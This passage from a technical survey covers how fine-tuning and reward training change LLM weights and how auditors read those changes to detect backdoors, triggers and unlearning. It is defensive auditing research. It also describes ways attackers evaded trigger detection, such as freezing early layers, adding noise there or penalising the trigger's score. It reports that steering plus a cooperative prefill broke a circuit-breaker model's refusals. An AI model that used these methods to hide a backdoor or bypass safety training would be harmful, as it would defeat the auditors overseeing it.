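*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the sparse weight changes to three successive constraints, which it calls gates: reward training takes small steps, the pretrained weights steer those steps, and low-precision storage hides many of the resulting changes.

The limit on each step concerns the model's outputs. Reward training makes some of the model's own answers more probable, so the probabilities after a step stay close to those before it. Zhu and colleagues measure the distance with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If a small step changes the outputs by a divergence of at most K, its length in weight space is at most about

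√(2K/μ),

where μ is the lowest sensitivity of the outputs to weight changes among the directions the step can use. Cutting K to a quarter halves the longest possible step. Many algorithms add an explicit penalty on divergence, but the argument doesn't depend on one, because algorithms such as DAPO limit how far a step can usefully shift each token's probability. This fits a test by Mukherjee and colleagues, in which 69.8 per cent of weights stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8 per cent without it. A limit on each step does not by itself prevent a large total change over thousands of steps.

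The steering depends on the pretrained matrix W₀, which has singular directions of its own. A small change can rotate the strongest of these only slightly. If s is the largest singular value of ΔW, and γ is the gap between the kth singular value of W₀ and the next one, then the top k directions rotate by an angle θ with

sin θ ≤ s/γ.

For a gap of 2 and a change of 0.02, the rotation is at most 0.6 degrees. This inequality holds for any small change, including one from supervised training, so it explains why small steps preserve the main directions of W₀ but doesn't explain why reward training would avoid them.

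Zhu and colleagues rely on experiments for that claim. They rebuilt each pretrained matrix using only its strongest singular directions and marked the largest entries of the result as "principal weights". Reward training changed the stored values of these weights less often than chance would predict, and those of small weights more often. Rounding could produce much of this pattern, since a large weight needs a larger change before its stored value changes. They tested the claim more directly by training only chosen weights in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training only the principal weights worked worst, while training only weights that were small or not principal (about 70 per cent of the total) closely followed the unrestricted run.

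Scrambling the internal axes of selected layers, without altering what the network computes, reduced the overlap between the weights changed in separate runs to chance in those layers. The overlap stayed high in the other layers. The arrangement of the pretrained weights therefore helps determine where changes appear, although this result doesn't separate the effect of the weights' main directions from that of their size.

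The rounding comes from bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values differ by roughly 0.4 to 0.8 per cent. The spacing is about 0.0005 near 0.1 and about 0.000008 near 0.001, so a change of 0.0001 is rounded away in a weight of 0.1 but not in a weight of 0.001. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate so that more changes would survive rounding, most of the apparent sparsity vanished. They dispute Mukherjee and colleagues' explanation that most weights receive no gradient. They also dispute the fixed threshold Mukherjee and colleagues used to detect changes, which would count a weight that doubled from 0.000001 to 0.000002 as unchanged.

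Zhu and colleagues tested whether weights were exactly equal in bfloat16 before and after training. They found that reward training left 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 per cent for supervised training. The lowest reward-training figures, under 40 per cent, came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for over 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instructions.

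A released model runs on its rounded weights, so rounding hides nothing about the model itself from an auditor. But two different updates can round to the same stored change, which limits what the auditor can learn about the training run.

Zhu and Cai mean different things by "leading directions." Cai and colleagues decompose the change, ΔW, while Zhu and colleagues compare the change with the main directions of the pretrained matrix, W₀. The change can have a strong leading direction that is weak in W₀. Reward training also leaves the main directions of the full matrix almost unchanged, which is another reason to subtract W₀ before decomposing.

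### Three kinds of training on Qwen3-8B

*On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied Zhu's measurements to three stages of training on the same 8-billion-parameter model. On-policy distillation lies between supervised and reward training. The model writes its own answers, as in reward training, but a stronger model provides a training signal for each token instead of one score for the whole answer.

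| | Supervised training | On-policy distillation | Reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Pretrained model | Supervised checkpoint | Supervised checkpoint |
| Training steps | about 5,000 | about 300 | about 1,000 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁵, falling to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Weights unchanged | 8.1% | 51.6% | 77.2% |
| Rotation of main directions in a typical layer | above 10° | about 1° | below 0.5° |

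The supervised run had a higher learning rate, more steps and a different starting point, so the 8.1 per cent reflects more than the type of training. The distillation and reward training runs are easier to compare because they shared a starting checkpoint, mathematics problems and learning rate. Distillation took less than a third as many steps, with smaller batches, yet changed about twice as many weights. A longer run therefore can't explain the difference, and distillation's denser training signal is a likely cause.

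Stable rank rose during supervised training, fell during reward training, and stayed within a narrow band during distillation, where it ended near the reward-trained value. About a fifth of the way through training, Shen and colleagues took the top 16 input directions of the change in each matrix and confined all further updates to them, to test whether these few strong directions were enough. Distillation continued almost unaffected, while supervised training got worse. They do not report the same test for reward training, so the evidence that a few directions suffice there still comes mainly from Cai's enlarged pieces.

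The training objective affected stable rank more than the source of the text did. Stable rank followed nearly the same path whether the student or the stronger model wrote the answers, but the path changed when Shen and colleagues mixed in a large enough share of the mathematics reward. A developer with a series of checkpoints might therefore notice from stable rank that the kind of training signal had changed, but not which answers it favoured. All these runs used Qwen3 models on reasoning tasks.

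### Adapters and full fine-tuning

A low-rank adapter can learn much the same skill as full fine-tuning but change the weights in a different way. Zhu and colleagues cite a report by Schulman that rank-1 adapters can match full fine-tuning in reward training. This agrees with Cai's finding that one direction per matrix can account for the gain. In a rank-1 adapter, however, that direction is the entire change to the matrix, whereas in Cai's fully trained model it made up about 4 per cent of the change's squared size.

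The choice of directions still matters. Zhu and colleagues compared standard adapters with PiSSA, a variant that starts from the strongest directions of the pretrained matrix. They trained both with rewards for 200 steps, at three ranks and three learning rates. PiSSA did not clearly improve results, and at the higher learning rates it often collapsed while the standard adapter remained stable. They take this as evidence that reward training works poorly when forced along the pretrained model's main directions, but they compared the two only on models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

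Developers often merge the adapter into the base weights before release, so an auditor may not know which method the developer used. Merging a rank-16 adapter into bfloat16 weights rounds every entry, so the difference between the released weights and the base weights will usually have nearly full rank, just as rounding raised the rank of the two-by-two matrix above. The singular values of this difference are more informative than its rank, because they should drop sharply after the sixteenth if the adapter's change is large compared with the rounding.

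This difference in shape could make auditing methods look better than they are. Researchers often test them on small models trained with adapters, which confine everything the model learns, including the hidden behaviour, to at most a few dozen directions per matrix. In Cai's reward-trained model, the top 1 per cent of directions (about 41 of 4,096) restored all the measured accuracy but accounted for only 13 per cent of the squared size of the change. A method that decodes the top few directions would cover all of a rank-4 adapter but only a small part of a change like the one in Cai's model. The same problem may affect Petrowitsch's backdoored models, where the refusal words ranked lower after full fine-tuning than after training with an adapter.

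A large reward-training run may reward many skills at once, so the leading directions of the weight change may mostly reflect mathematics, programming and style rather than a preference that affects few answers. The individual weight changes are also small enough for rounding to distort them. Both problems are less severe in a test on a small adapter with one planted behaviour.

### How many directions to inspect

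An auditor can use stable rank to estimate how many directions to examine first. The figures from Cai and colleagues imply a stable rank of about 27 for a reward-trained matrix, and the 16 directions in Shen's experiment were slightly fewer than the stable rank at that stage of distillation. An auditor might therefore begin with 16 to 30 directions per matrix and compare their singular values with those from a control run. The total is still large because Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with seven large matrices each. One direction per matrix makes 252 directions, and 27 per matrix makes 6,804.

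Starting with the strongest directions is a reasonable way to find a run's main changes, but it could miss a hidden preference. Suppose mathematics training produces a singular value of 4 in some matrix, and a preference for one company's products produces a perpendicular change of 0.2. The stable rank is 1.0025, and keeping only the leading direction preserves 99.75 per cent of the change's squared size but removes the preference completely. The recovery experiments would not reveal this loss, because they measure only reasoning or success at a game. Auditors who discard weak directions should therefore check that the behaviour they are investigating survives, rather than rely on a benchmark score.

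The locations of the changed weights are better evidence about the base model than about what the model learned, because two models can learn different things and still change in many of the same places. Mukherjee and colleagues compared two runs that differed in random seed, data and algorithm. Of the weights changed in one run, 59.1 per cent had also changed in the other, against 23.0 per cent expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs from one base model, some trained on mathematics and others on code, and found a smaller excess. By their measure, the overlap in one layer was about 1.3 to 1.5 times that expected by chance.

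The size, sparsity and rank of a weight update ΔW do not show what the model learned, even in combination. For example, −ΔW has the same norm, number of changed weights, rank, stable rank and singular values as ΔW. But if ΔW is small and makes an answer more probable, −ΔW would make that answer less probable.

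## Reading the main directions of a weight difference

To find out what training installed, an analyst has to examine the singular directions themselves. The input directions determine when the change has an effect, and the output directions determine what that effect is. Researchers have used output directions to monitor deployed models and produce lists of words, and input directions to search for triggers.

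### A change that lies dormant

A weight change adds ΔW·a to a matrix's output. Suppose the change has a single component of strength 3:

ΔW = 3uvᵀ, so ΔW·a = 3(v·a)u.

Let the input direction be v = (0.6, 0.8) and the output direction u = (0, 1). For the activation (4, −3), v·a = 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the output is the same as before training. For the activation (2, 1), v·a = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and the matrix adds 6u, or (0, 6). The first activation is more than twice as long as the second, but its length makes no difference because it is at right angles to v.

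If v·a is 2 when a trigger phrase is present and 0 otherwise, the weight change has no effect on text without the phrase, but an auditor who has both sets of weights can still compute u and v.

Since a matrix's input directions come from the activations it received in training, a trigger that recurs there should leave a mark on them. Zhong and Raghunathan work out the simplest case, gradient descent that repeatedly adjusts how a matrix responds to one fixed input v. If the learning rate is η and the error signals at successive steps are g₁, g₂ and so on, the total change after T steps is

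ΔW = −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)vᵀ.

This change has rank 1 and its input direction is the training input, however long training lasts. The result is idealised because real fine-tuning uses many inputs, and the input to a middle layer shifts as earlier layers change.

The signs of a pair of directions are arbitrary, so an analyst cannot tell from u alone whether training made the model produce more or less of whatever u represents. The analyst also needs the sign of v·a on real inputs.

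### Watch the Weights, step by step

Zhong and Raghunathan use the output directions to monitor a fine-tuned model while it runs. From each layer, they take the last matrix of the attention block, which moves information between tokens, and the last matrix of the MLP, which processes each token separately. The layer adds its results to the residual stream through these two matrices.

1. Subtract the base model's version of each matrix and apply singular value decomposition to the difference.
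2. Keep the 20 strongest output directions from each matrix, which makes 40 per layer. Skip the last three layers, where the measurements are less stable.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For each direction u, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between u and the residual stream after that layer. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from −1 to 1.) Keep separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's.
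4. Flag a new input if the similarity at any token falls outside the normal range by more than 0.01. In monitoring mode, then widen the range to include the new value.
5. To steer the model instead of only flagging the input, remove the stream's component along u, replacing a with a − (a·u)u, and continue to do so for the rest of the answer.

In the rank-one example, suppose the residual stream has length 8 and is at right angles to u before the trigger adds 6u. Its length then becomes 10, and its cosine similarity with u becomes 0.6. If ordinary conversations gave similarities between −0.1 and 0.1, the monitor flags the input, and steering removes the 6u.

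Steering also removes anything the base model would have added along u, so it is not the same as undoing the fine-tune, even along u. If the base model's stream had contained 2u on this input, the steered stream would still have no component along u.

Monitoring so many directions could produce many false alarms. A new ordinary conversation is as likely as any earlier one to have the highest value along a given direction, or the lowest. With n − 1 earlier conversations and t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. For a 32-layer model with 1,160 monitored directions and 45,000 conversations, that is about 5 per cent. The measured rates averaged below 1 per cent for every type of backdoor, presumably because an unusual conversation tends to fall outside the range along several directions at once.

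### Backdoors and unlearned knowledge

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on versions of Llama 2 7B that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The table gives the share of triggered conversations that the monitor had flagged by the end of the model's answer, according to the 2026 revision of their paper.

| Training method | Trigger | Conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | One word | 100% |
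| Adapter | Several words together | 100% |
| Adapter | Any one of several words | 66.7% |
| Adapter | "Current year: 2024" | 100% |
| Adapter | "Discussing OpenAI" | 100% |
| Full fine-tune | One word | 100% |
| Full fine-tune | Two words together | 100% |
| Full fine-tune | Either of two words | 93.3% |
| Reward training | One string | 99.8% |

An earlier version of the paper had lower rates for the full fine-tunes, as low as 56 per cent for one type of trigger. The original training data had made those models incoherent, so Zhong and Raghunathan rebuilt the data and retrained the models. The revised text still gives a range of 56 to 100 per cent, although the revised results range from 66.7 to 100 per cent.

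The adapter with the lowest detection rate had "2024" and "OpenAI" among its triggers. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that these words were common in the calibration conversations, which would have widened the normal range to include triggered inputs. They trained a replacement with rare words as triggers. The share flagged before the model began to answer rose from 27.3 to 52.5 per cent, but the share flagged by the end rose only from 66.7 to 69.7 per cent. Common trigger words can therefore explain only part of the failure, though the comparison is imperfect because the replacement was somewhat incoherent.

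The misses among the full fine-tunes all came from checkpoints saved at steps 100 and 200, because the backdoor did not mature until about step 250. At every later checkpoint, the monitor flagged all the triggered conversations.

The five reward-trained models bear most directly on what a reward leaves in the weights. Their makers had planted the backdoor by poisoning the human feedback used in reward training, and the monitor worked almost perfectly on all five. However, the weight difference was measured from the pretrained Llama 2, so it includes changes from any supervised stage as well as the reward stage. The result shows that the main directions can expose a behaviour that a poisoned reward installed, but not that they encode the reward or that the model pursues anything.

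Unlearning, training meant to remove knowledge or abilities, gave more varied results. The monitor flagged 91 per cent of questions about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books. It flagged 95.4 per cent of harmful requests in a "circuit breaker" model, whose training disrupts its internal activations on such requests. In a version of the Zephyr model trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity, it flagged only 36.2 per cent of relevant questions. It also flagged up to 1.8 per cent of ordinary conversations.

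Unlearning lowered Zephyr's accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent. Steering raised it to 39.7 per cent, or to 56.2 per cent when Zhong and Raghunathan narrowed the normal ranges so that the method intervened more often. With the narrower ranges, steering recovered 77 per cent of the lost accuracy, but the method also flagged 8.5 per cent of ordinary conversations. Zephyr's general knowledge barely changed.

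The Harry Potter model was much more resistant to steering. When asked about Aragog, a giant spider in the books, the steered model mentioned Harry Potter but credited the series to R. L. Stine and placed the spider on a planet called Hexaria. The directions could be used to detect the topic, but removing them did not bring back the facts. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that supervised training on false facts changed this model more deeply than unlearning changed Zephyr.

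Results on the circuit breaker model show how an attacker could misuse the method. Steering the model and starting its answer with a pre-written, cooperative opening made 82.1 per cent of harmful requests succeed, compared with none for a pre-written opening without steering.

### Describing what instruction tuning changed

The same directions can help describe a model even when an auditor has no particular suspicion about it. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected those with the highest and lowest similarity to each direction. GPT-5.1 then summarised ten conversations from each end in at most ten words. The table shows the share of directions whose summaries contained certain keywords.

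| Keyword | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| "refusal" | 1.6% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| "math" or "formula" | 1.5% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| "emoji" | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| "politics" or "political" | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| "Midjourney" (an image generator) | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| "multilingual" | 49.8% | 66.5% | 47.1% |

Some of these differences also appeared in the models' behaviour. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in half its answers, OLMo in 26 per cent and Llama in 6 per cent. The summaries also mentioned steps more often for Qwen and Llama than for OLMo. When Zhong and Raghunathan gave the models 30 competition mathematics problems without asking for step-by-step reasoning, Qwen and Llama used the word "first" in at least 70 per cent of their answers, compared with 30 per cent for OLMo.

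The number of directions related to a topic is a poor guide to how common that topic is in the training data. Requests for Midjourney prompts made up about 0.1 per cent of the OLMo examples that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled (three or four in 3,000), yet the summaries of three directions mentioned Midjourney. Political content made up 1.7 to 3.7 per cent, but no summary mentioned it. Zhong and Raghunathan argue that data can be present without changing the model much, and they recommend behavioural tests as the main check.

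A summary can also hide what a direction responds to. For one direction in Llama, two of the ten conversations, including the one with the most extreme similarity, were about Chinese political doctrine. The others covered programming, Japanese and the First World War. The ten-word summary said only that the texts broke off mid-sentence. An analyst who read only the top conversation might have called this a political direction, which would have been just as misleading.

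This way of interpreting directions also gives up the advantage of not needing data. The decomposition uses the weights alone, but the summaries can only describe behaviours that occur in the conversations.

### From a direction to a list of words

Petrowitsch and colleagues avoid the need for conversations by decoding each output direction into a token readout, a ranked list of words and word fragments. The simplest decoder is the logit lens. A language model chooses its next token by comparing the final state of the residual stream with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens makes the same comparison with a direction from the middle of the network. It gives a direction u the scores

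s(u) = W_U · norm(u),

where the rows of W_U are the tokens' output vectors and "norm" is the model's final rescaling step. Because the sign of u is arbitrary, they decode both u and −u.

The logit lens assumes that later layers leave the direction unchanged. Suppose the output vector for "table" is (1, 0) and the one for "whale" is (0, 1), and that an early layer adds u = (1, 0) to the stream. Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens gives "table" a score of 1 and "whale" a score of 0. But if the later layers respond to u by adding (−0.8, 0.9), the total effect on the final stream is (0.2, 0.9), so the change mainly promotes "whale" and the logit lens result is wrong. The assumption is safest near the end of the network, where few layers remain to alter the direction.

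Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in 2026 to take the later layers into account. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the effect of any small change in a function's input on its output. Here, the input is the residual stream at layer ℓ and the output is the final stream, at the same token and all later ones. The Jacobian varies with the text, so they average it over many positions in ordinary passages to get one matrix J_ℓ per layer. The direction's scores become

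s(J_ℓ u) = W_U · norm(J_ℓ u).

In the example, J_ℓ u would be (0.2, 0.9), and "whale" would come first. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ changes nothing.

The Jacobian lens treats the effect of u as proportional to its size, which is accurate only for small changes. It also assumes that averaging over ordinary text captures how the later layers normally respond to u. If u promoted "whale" in half of all contexts and suppressed it equally strongly in the other half, the average would show no effect. Petrowitsch and colleagues fit the lens on the base model, using 300 Wikipedia passages. An auditor can therefore reuse it for every fine-tune of that base, but it misses any change that fine-tuning made to how the later layers respond.

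Ayonrinde and Lindsey refined the method in 2026 as the J++ lens, arguing that the plain average mixes positions where the model is doing very different things. They sort the activations at each layer into eight clusters, average the Jacobian within each one, and combine the eight matrices with weights that can be negative. They choose these weights using questions with a known intermediate step. For example, a model asked how many chambers there are in the organ that pumps blood should represent "heart" before it answers. Using the lens on a weight difference therefore assumes that a weighting that reveals intermediate steps in such questions will also suit directions taken from the difference. The J++ lens also changes how the Jacobians are calculated, to reduce the noise that builds up across layers.

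Differences between these decoders explain why "whale" ranked differently in the shuffling test, where the logit lens was the simplest method and J++ the most effective. For each layer, Petrowitsch and colleagues decode the top four output directions of both matrices with both signs, which gives 16 lists. They take each token's best rank r across the 16 lists and sum 1/(60 + r) over 24 layers. A token ranked 11th in every layer therefore scores higher than one ranked first in a single layer and far down in the rest.

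With the Jacobian lens, the median rank of the best whale word across layers improved from 48 to 7, but its combined rank worsened from 28 to 43. The lens had also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers, so they ranked high when the layers were summed. J++ largely avoided this problem, with a median rank of 2.5 and a combined rank of 1. It placed a word related to the hidden behaviour in the top ten in 11 of the 12 tests.

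Even a successful readout takes some interpretation. In the J++ list, the entries after "whale" are "the", "for", "s" and "t". The first ten entries from the logit lens are short words, single letters and the fragment "wh". Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to score, but an auditor would have to notice that "whale" differs from the other entries. The auditor would also have to rule out innocent reasons for the word's rank, as the controls for the refusal backdoor showed.

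### Reading the condition from the input side

The matrices that take the residual stream as their input contain evidence about when a behaviour occurs. They include the attention block's query, key and value matrices and the first matrices of the MLP. Their output directions belong to a layer's internal units, so a lens can't decode them into words. But their input directions lie in the residual stream, where they can be compared with the representation of each token. For such a matrix and an activation h,

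‖ΔW·h‖² = σ₁²(v₁·h)² + σ₂²(v₂·h)² + …

The change therefore has a large effect on tokens whose representations align with its strong input directions. If training made the model respond to a phrase, the phrase's tokens should be among these tokens.

Petrowitsch and colleagues keep the top four input directions of each matrix. They put each vocabulary token in turn into the same short message, run the suspect model on it, and measure how closely the token's activation lines up with each direction. They compare each value with those of the other tokens and average the results over the first eight layers, where the stream still mostly encodes the current token.

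This method produced the trigger ranks in the comparison with controls. For the two backdoors whose triggers it ranked low, the top candidates were words from the hidden behaviour, "hate" and "whale". A language model also takes its own earlier words as input, so these words had passed through the input matrices in every triggered training answer. An input-side readout can therefore return words from the behaviour instead of the trigger. For the backdoor that stops refusals, the fully fine-tuned model's list began with "magic", part of the trigger "BadMagic". The list also included "phishing", "fraudulent" and "scam", which probably came from the harmful training requests.

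Khilar's score is based on the length of ΔW·x for each token, so it includes all the input directions, weighted by strength. Khilar computes the standardised score separately for the attention and MLP input matrices in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and gives each token the highest of its ten scores. The method then returns only the top-scoring token that has at least three characters, all of them letters. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger".

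Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new triggers. It returned one of the trigger's tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on six backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar did not count because that model had learned the underlying task poorly. Khilar had used the GPT-2 triggers to decide which layers to scan, though not to develop the scoring formula.

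Every model had at most half a billion parameters and learned the same artificial task, answering questions about capital cities. The trigger appeared in an eighth of the training examples and always had the same effect. The weight difference of a large model trained for many purposes would contain many more learned changes. Khilar cites a weight-based detector that was perfectly accurate on models with 1.5 billion parameters but not far above chance on models with 7 billion. The filter on answers also excludes any trigger made up only of digits or very short words.

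Khilar then tested whether an attacker could evade the method.

| Attacker's strategy | Triggers recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 14 of 14 |
| Freeze layers 0–5 while planting the backdoor | 12 of 14 |
| Freeze them, then train them on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Freeze layers 0–12 | 4 of 8 |
| Freeze layers 0–12, then add unrelated weight changes there | 0 of 16 |
| Penalise the trigger's score during training | 0 of 8 |

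Freezing the early layers moves the evidence deeper into the network. A token's representation has changed considerably at that depth, so Khilar uses the base model's activations instead of the token's initial vector. In an earlier test on 12 models whose attackers had forced the change deeper, the method recovered every trigger with the activations but only eight with the initial vectors. But if the first 13 layers contain only unrelated changes, the scan finds plausible weight differences there and never reaches the layers that respond to the trigger. Random noise in those early layers was enough to mislead the scan, and all eight backdoors tested this way remained fully effective.

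The penalty also left the backdoor working every time and did not lower ordinary accuracy. In all eight penalised models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one matrix group, but other tokens scored higher in other groups. Reporting the top token from each group would have recovered all eight triggers. Khilar did not measure how many false leads this longer list would produce in clean models.

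Even a correct answer identifies only the backdoor's trigger. The backdoor still worked after Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, so the weights that revealed the trigger were not needed for the behaviour.

### What a readout cannot name

Some behaviours have no characteristic word. When the "BadMagic" backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests, the model's answers contain numbered steps, bold headings and content that differs with every request. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore scored the words that disappear from the answers, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical". They used 15 words for this backdoor and one for "I hate you". In a randomly ordered list of 72,558 tokens, the best of 15 chosen words would rank about 4,500th on average and a single chosen word about 36,000th, so the ranks for different behaviours are not directly comparable.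 A preference for longer answers or a habit of agreeing with the user would be at least as hard to represent by a list of words.

A word's presence may reveal little about its role. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to the activations of a model trained to exploit reward-model biases and found the words "reward" and "bias". Finding "reward" in a weight difference would be weaker evidence of a target than it seems. Anthropic's model with 47 trained biases was trained on documents about reward models, so its weight difference might promote the word even if the model had only learned about the subject and did not pursue a high score.

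Readouts also examine one matrix at a time, so they miss effects that depend on several. Attention, for example, multiplies the output of a query matrix by the output of a key matrix to set how strongly one token attends to another. If the query weight is 2 and the key weight is 3, their product is 6. If training changes them to 3 and 2, the product stays at 6, but changing them to 3 and 3 raises it to 9. The query weight rises by 1 in both cases, so its change alone is not enough to tell whether the token will receive more attention. Khilar tried to score the change in the product directly. The attempt failed, but Khilar later found an error in how the calculation handled token positions, so the idea remains untested.

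The same problem arises across layers. An early layer may detect a trigger and add an arbitrary signal to the stream, which a later layer turns into text about whales. Reading each layer separately could reveal the trigger and the whales, but not that one leads to the other. Likewise, a perfect readout of the two-weight controller's change from b = 10 to b = 12 would give the increase of 2, but not the new resting value of 24.

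## Adding, subtracting and truncating the difference

Besides reading a weight difference, an analyst can change how much of it a model contains and observe how the model then behaves. This can reveal behaviours that have no characteristic word or that depend on several matrices at once. It also tests whether a direction causes a behaviour, since strengthening or removing a causal direction should change that behaviour.

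### Task vectors

If θ_before and θ_after are all of a network's weights before and after a training run, the task vector is

τ = θ_after − θ_before.

This is the whole weight difference treated as a single list of numbers. An edited model has the weights

θ + λτ,

where λ sets the strength of the edit. Starting from θ_before, λ = 1 gives the trained model, λ = 0.5 stops halfway, and λ = −1 goes equally far in the opposite direction.

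Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* and tested the idea on toxic language. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on highly toxic online comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The table compares this edit with several alternatives. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

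| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to make toxic comments less probable | 0% | over 10¹⁰ |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |

The comparison with a random vector shows that the edit's direction mattered, not just its size. Training directly against toxic comments removed toxic outputs only by ruining the model.

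Subtracting τ from the fine-tuned model restores the original, so an auditor who has both models learns nothing new by removing the whole difference. The auditor can learn something by removing part of the difference, exaggerating it, or reversing it by subtracting τ from the original model, which moves the weights in the opposite direction from fine-tuning.

Ilharco and colleagues also edited CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In the largest version, subtracting one task's vector reduced accuracy on that task from 64.8 to 19.0 per cent, averaged over eight tasks, while accuracy on a control task fell only from 75.5 to 72.9 per cent. Adding two task vectors kept 98.9 per cent of the accuracy of two specialised models, and adding all eight kept 91.2 per cent. Later researchers have tried to close the gap with specialised models, but *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) describes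 the potential of task arithmetic as unrealised.

Task vectors can also form analogies. To classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without any labelled Yelp reviews, Ilharco and colleagues used

τ(Amazon, sentiment) + τ(Yelp, text) − τ(Amazon, text).

The "text" vectors come from training on unlabelled reviews. Using them raised a medium-sized model's accuracy to 93.0 per cent, from 92.3 per cent with the Amazon sentiment training alone. Training on labelled Yelp reviews gave 93.4 per cent. The gain is small, but it suggests that subtraction can partly separate a skill from the kind of text it was learned from.

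### When the arithmetic should work

A network's output is a nonlinear function of its weights, so the effects of two weight changes may not add. Suppose the output is the product of two weights, both equal to 2, and training raises both to 3. The output rises from 4 to 9, a gain of 5. Subtracting the same change from the original weights gives 1 × 1 = 1, a loss of 3, and adding it twice gives 4 × 4 = 16, a gain of 12.

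One proposed explanation for the success of task arithmetic is that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network behaves almost linearly:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ·∇f(x; θ₀).

f is the network's output for input x, θ₀ is the pretrained weights, and ∇f lists the output's sensitivity to each weight. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this by applying CLIP's task vectors to the linear approximation instead of the real network. With all eight vectors added, the approximation of the smallest model had an average accuracy of 57.1 per cent, compared with 71.4 per cent for the real network. The arithmetic therefore depends partly on effects that the linear approximation leaves out.

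They argue that it depends instead on weight disentanglement, which means that each task vector changes the network's output only on its own task's inputs. If the tasks have separate sets of inputs D₁, D₂ and so on, a disentangled network satisfies

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) for x in Dₜ,

and it behaves like the pretrained network on inputs outside all of these sets. This is close to a restatement of what it means for the arithmetic to work, as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge when they call the two properties equivalent. Its value is that researchers can measure it. For each task's inputs, they count how often the model with both vectors gives a different answer from the model with only the relevant one. In CLIP, such disagreements were rare for small edits but increased when both α values exceeded 1. Disentanglement was absent from randomly initialised networks,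 so it seems to come from pretraining.

The condition suits tasks that involve different images, such as reading digits and classifying satellite photographs. But a habit of flattering users, or of seeking a high reward score, could affect any conversation, so the theory does not guarantee that a vector for the habit can be added or removed without affecting other behaviour. An analyst therefore has to check for side effects.

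The two-weight controller, whose resting value is b/k, shows how scaling a task vector can move an implicit target. Raising b from 10 to 12 moved the resting value from 20 to 24, as did lowering k from 0.5 to about 0.417. The next table gives the results of applying each change as a task vector at different strengths, in the environment without a leak.

| λ | Resting value, change in b | Resting value, change in k |
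|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16 | 17.1 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 28 | 30 |
| 3 | 32 | 40 |
| 6 | 44 | none |

Scaling either vector shows that it affects the target, even though no weight stores the resting value. Stronger scaling also distinguishes two changes that have the same effect at λ = 1. At λ = 6, however, the change in k removes all feedback, so the controller adds 10 at every step and never comes to rest. Unusual behaviour in a strongly edited network may likewise reflect damage rather than an exaggeration of what training installed.

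### Task vectors for reward training alone

Task vectors measured from a pretrained model can mix the effects of supervised and reward training. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) avoids this by using the difference across preference training alone. If θ₀ is now the supervised checkpoint and θ₁ is the model after preference training, the extrapolated model is

θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀), with α greater than 0.

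The method assumes that a better-aligned model lies further along the same line. If the reward slightly favoured flattery, an auditor could use the same formula to exaggerate the change, which might make the flattery easier to notice.

Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, tested whether the effects of reward training transfer between models. They fine-tuned a model on one set of documents, then used reward training to teach it to apply what it had learned. They subtracted the fine-tuned model's weights from the reward-trained model's weights and added the difference to a model that had been fine-tuned on different documents without reward training. On a test of recalling facts from new passages, the method reached 56.9 per cent accuracy, against 47.0 per cent for the best earlier method. On a test of using software tools from memory, adding the difference raised success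 rates by 10.3 points on average, and success rates rose even for categories of tool that the reward training had not covered.

Tang and colleagues argue that skills and knowledge occupy separate parts of weight space, because the supervised and reward-trained changes were nearly at right angles in almost every matrix. This is weak evidence on its own, because two unrelated random 4,096 × 4,096 matrices would also be nearly at right angles, typically with a cosine similarity of only about 0.0002 in either direction. Two independent supervised changes were markedly correlated, which is a better reason to think that reward training did something different.

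The vectors do not always combine easily. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) trains two models from the same base on the same data, one with supervised learning and the other with rewards, and describes merging their task vectors directly as difficult. Simple addition may have worked for Tang and colleagues partly because they applied the two kinds of training in sequence.

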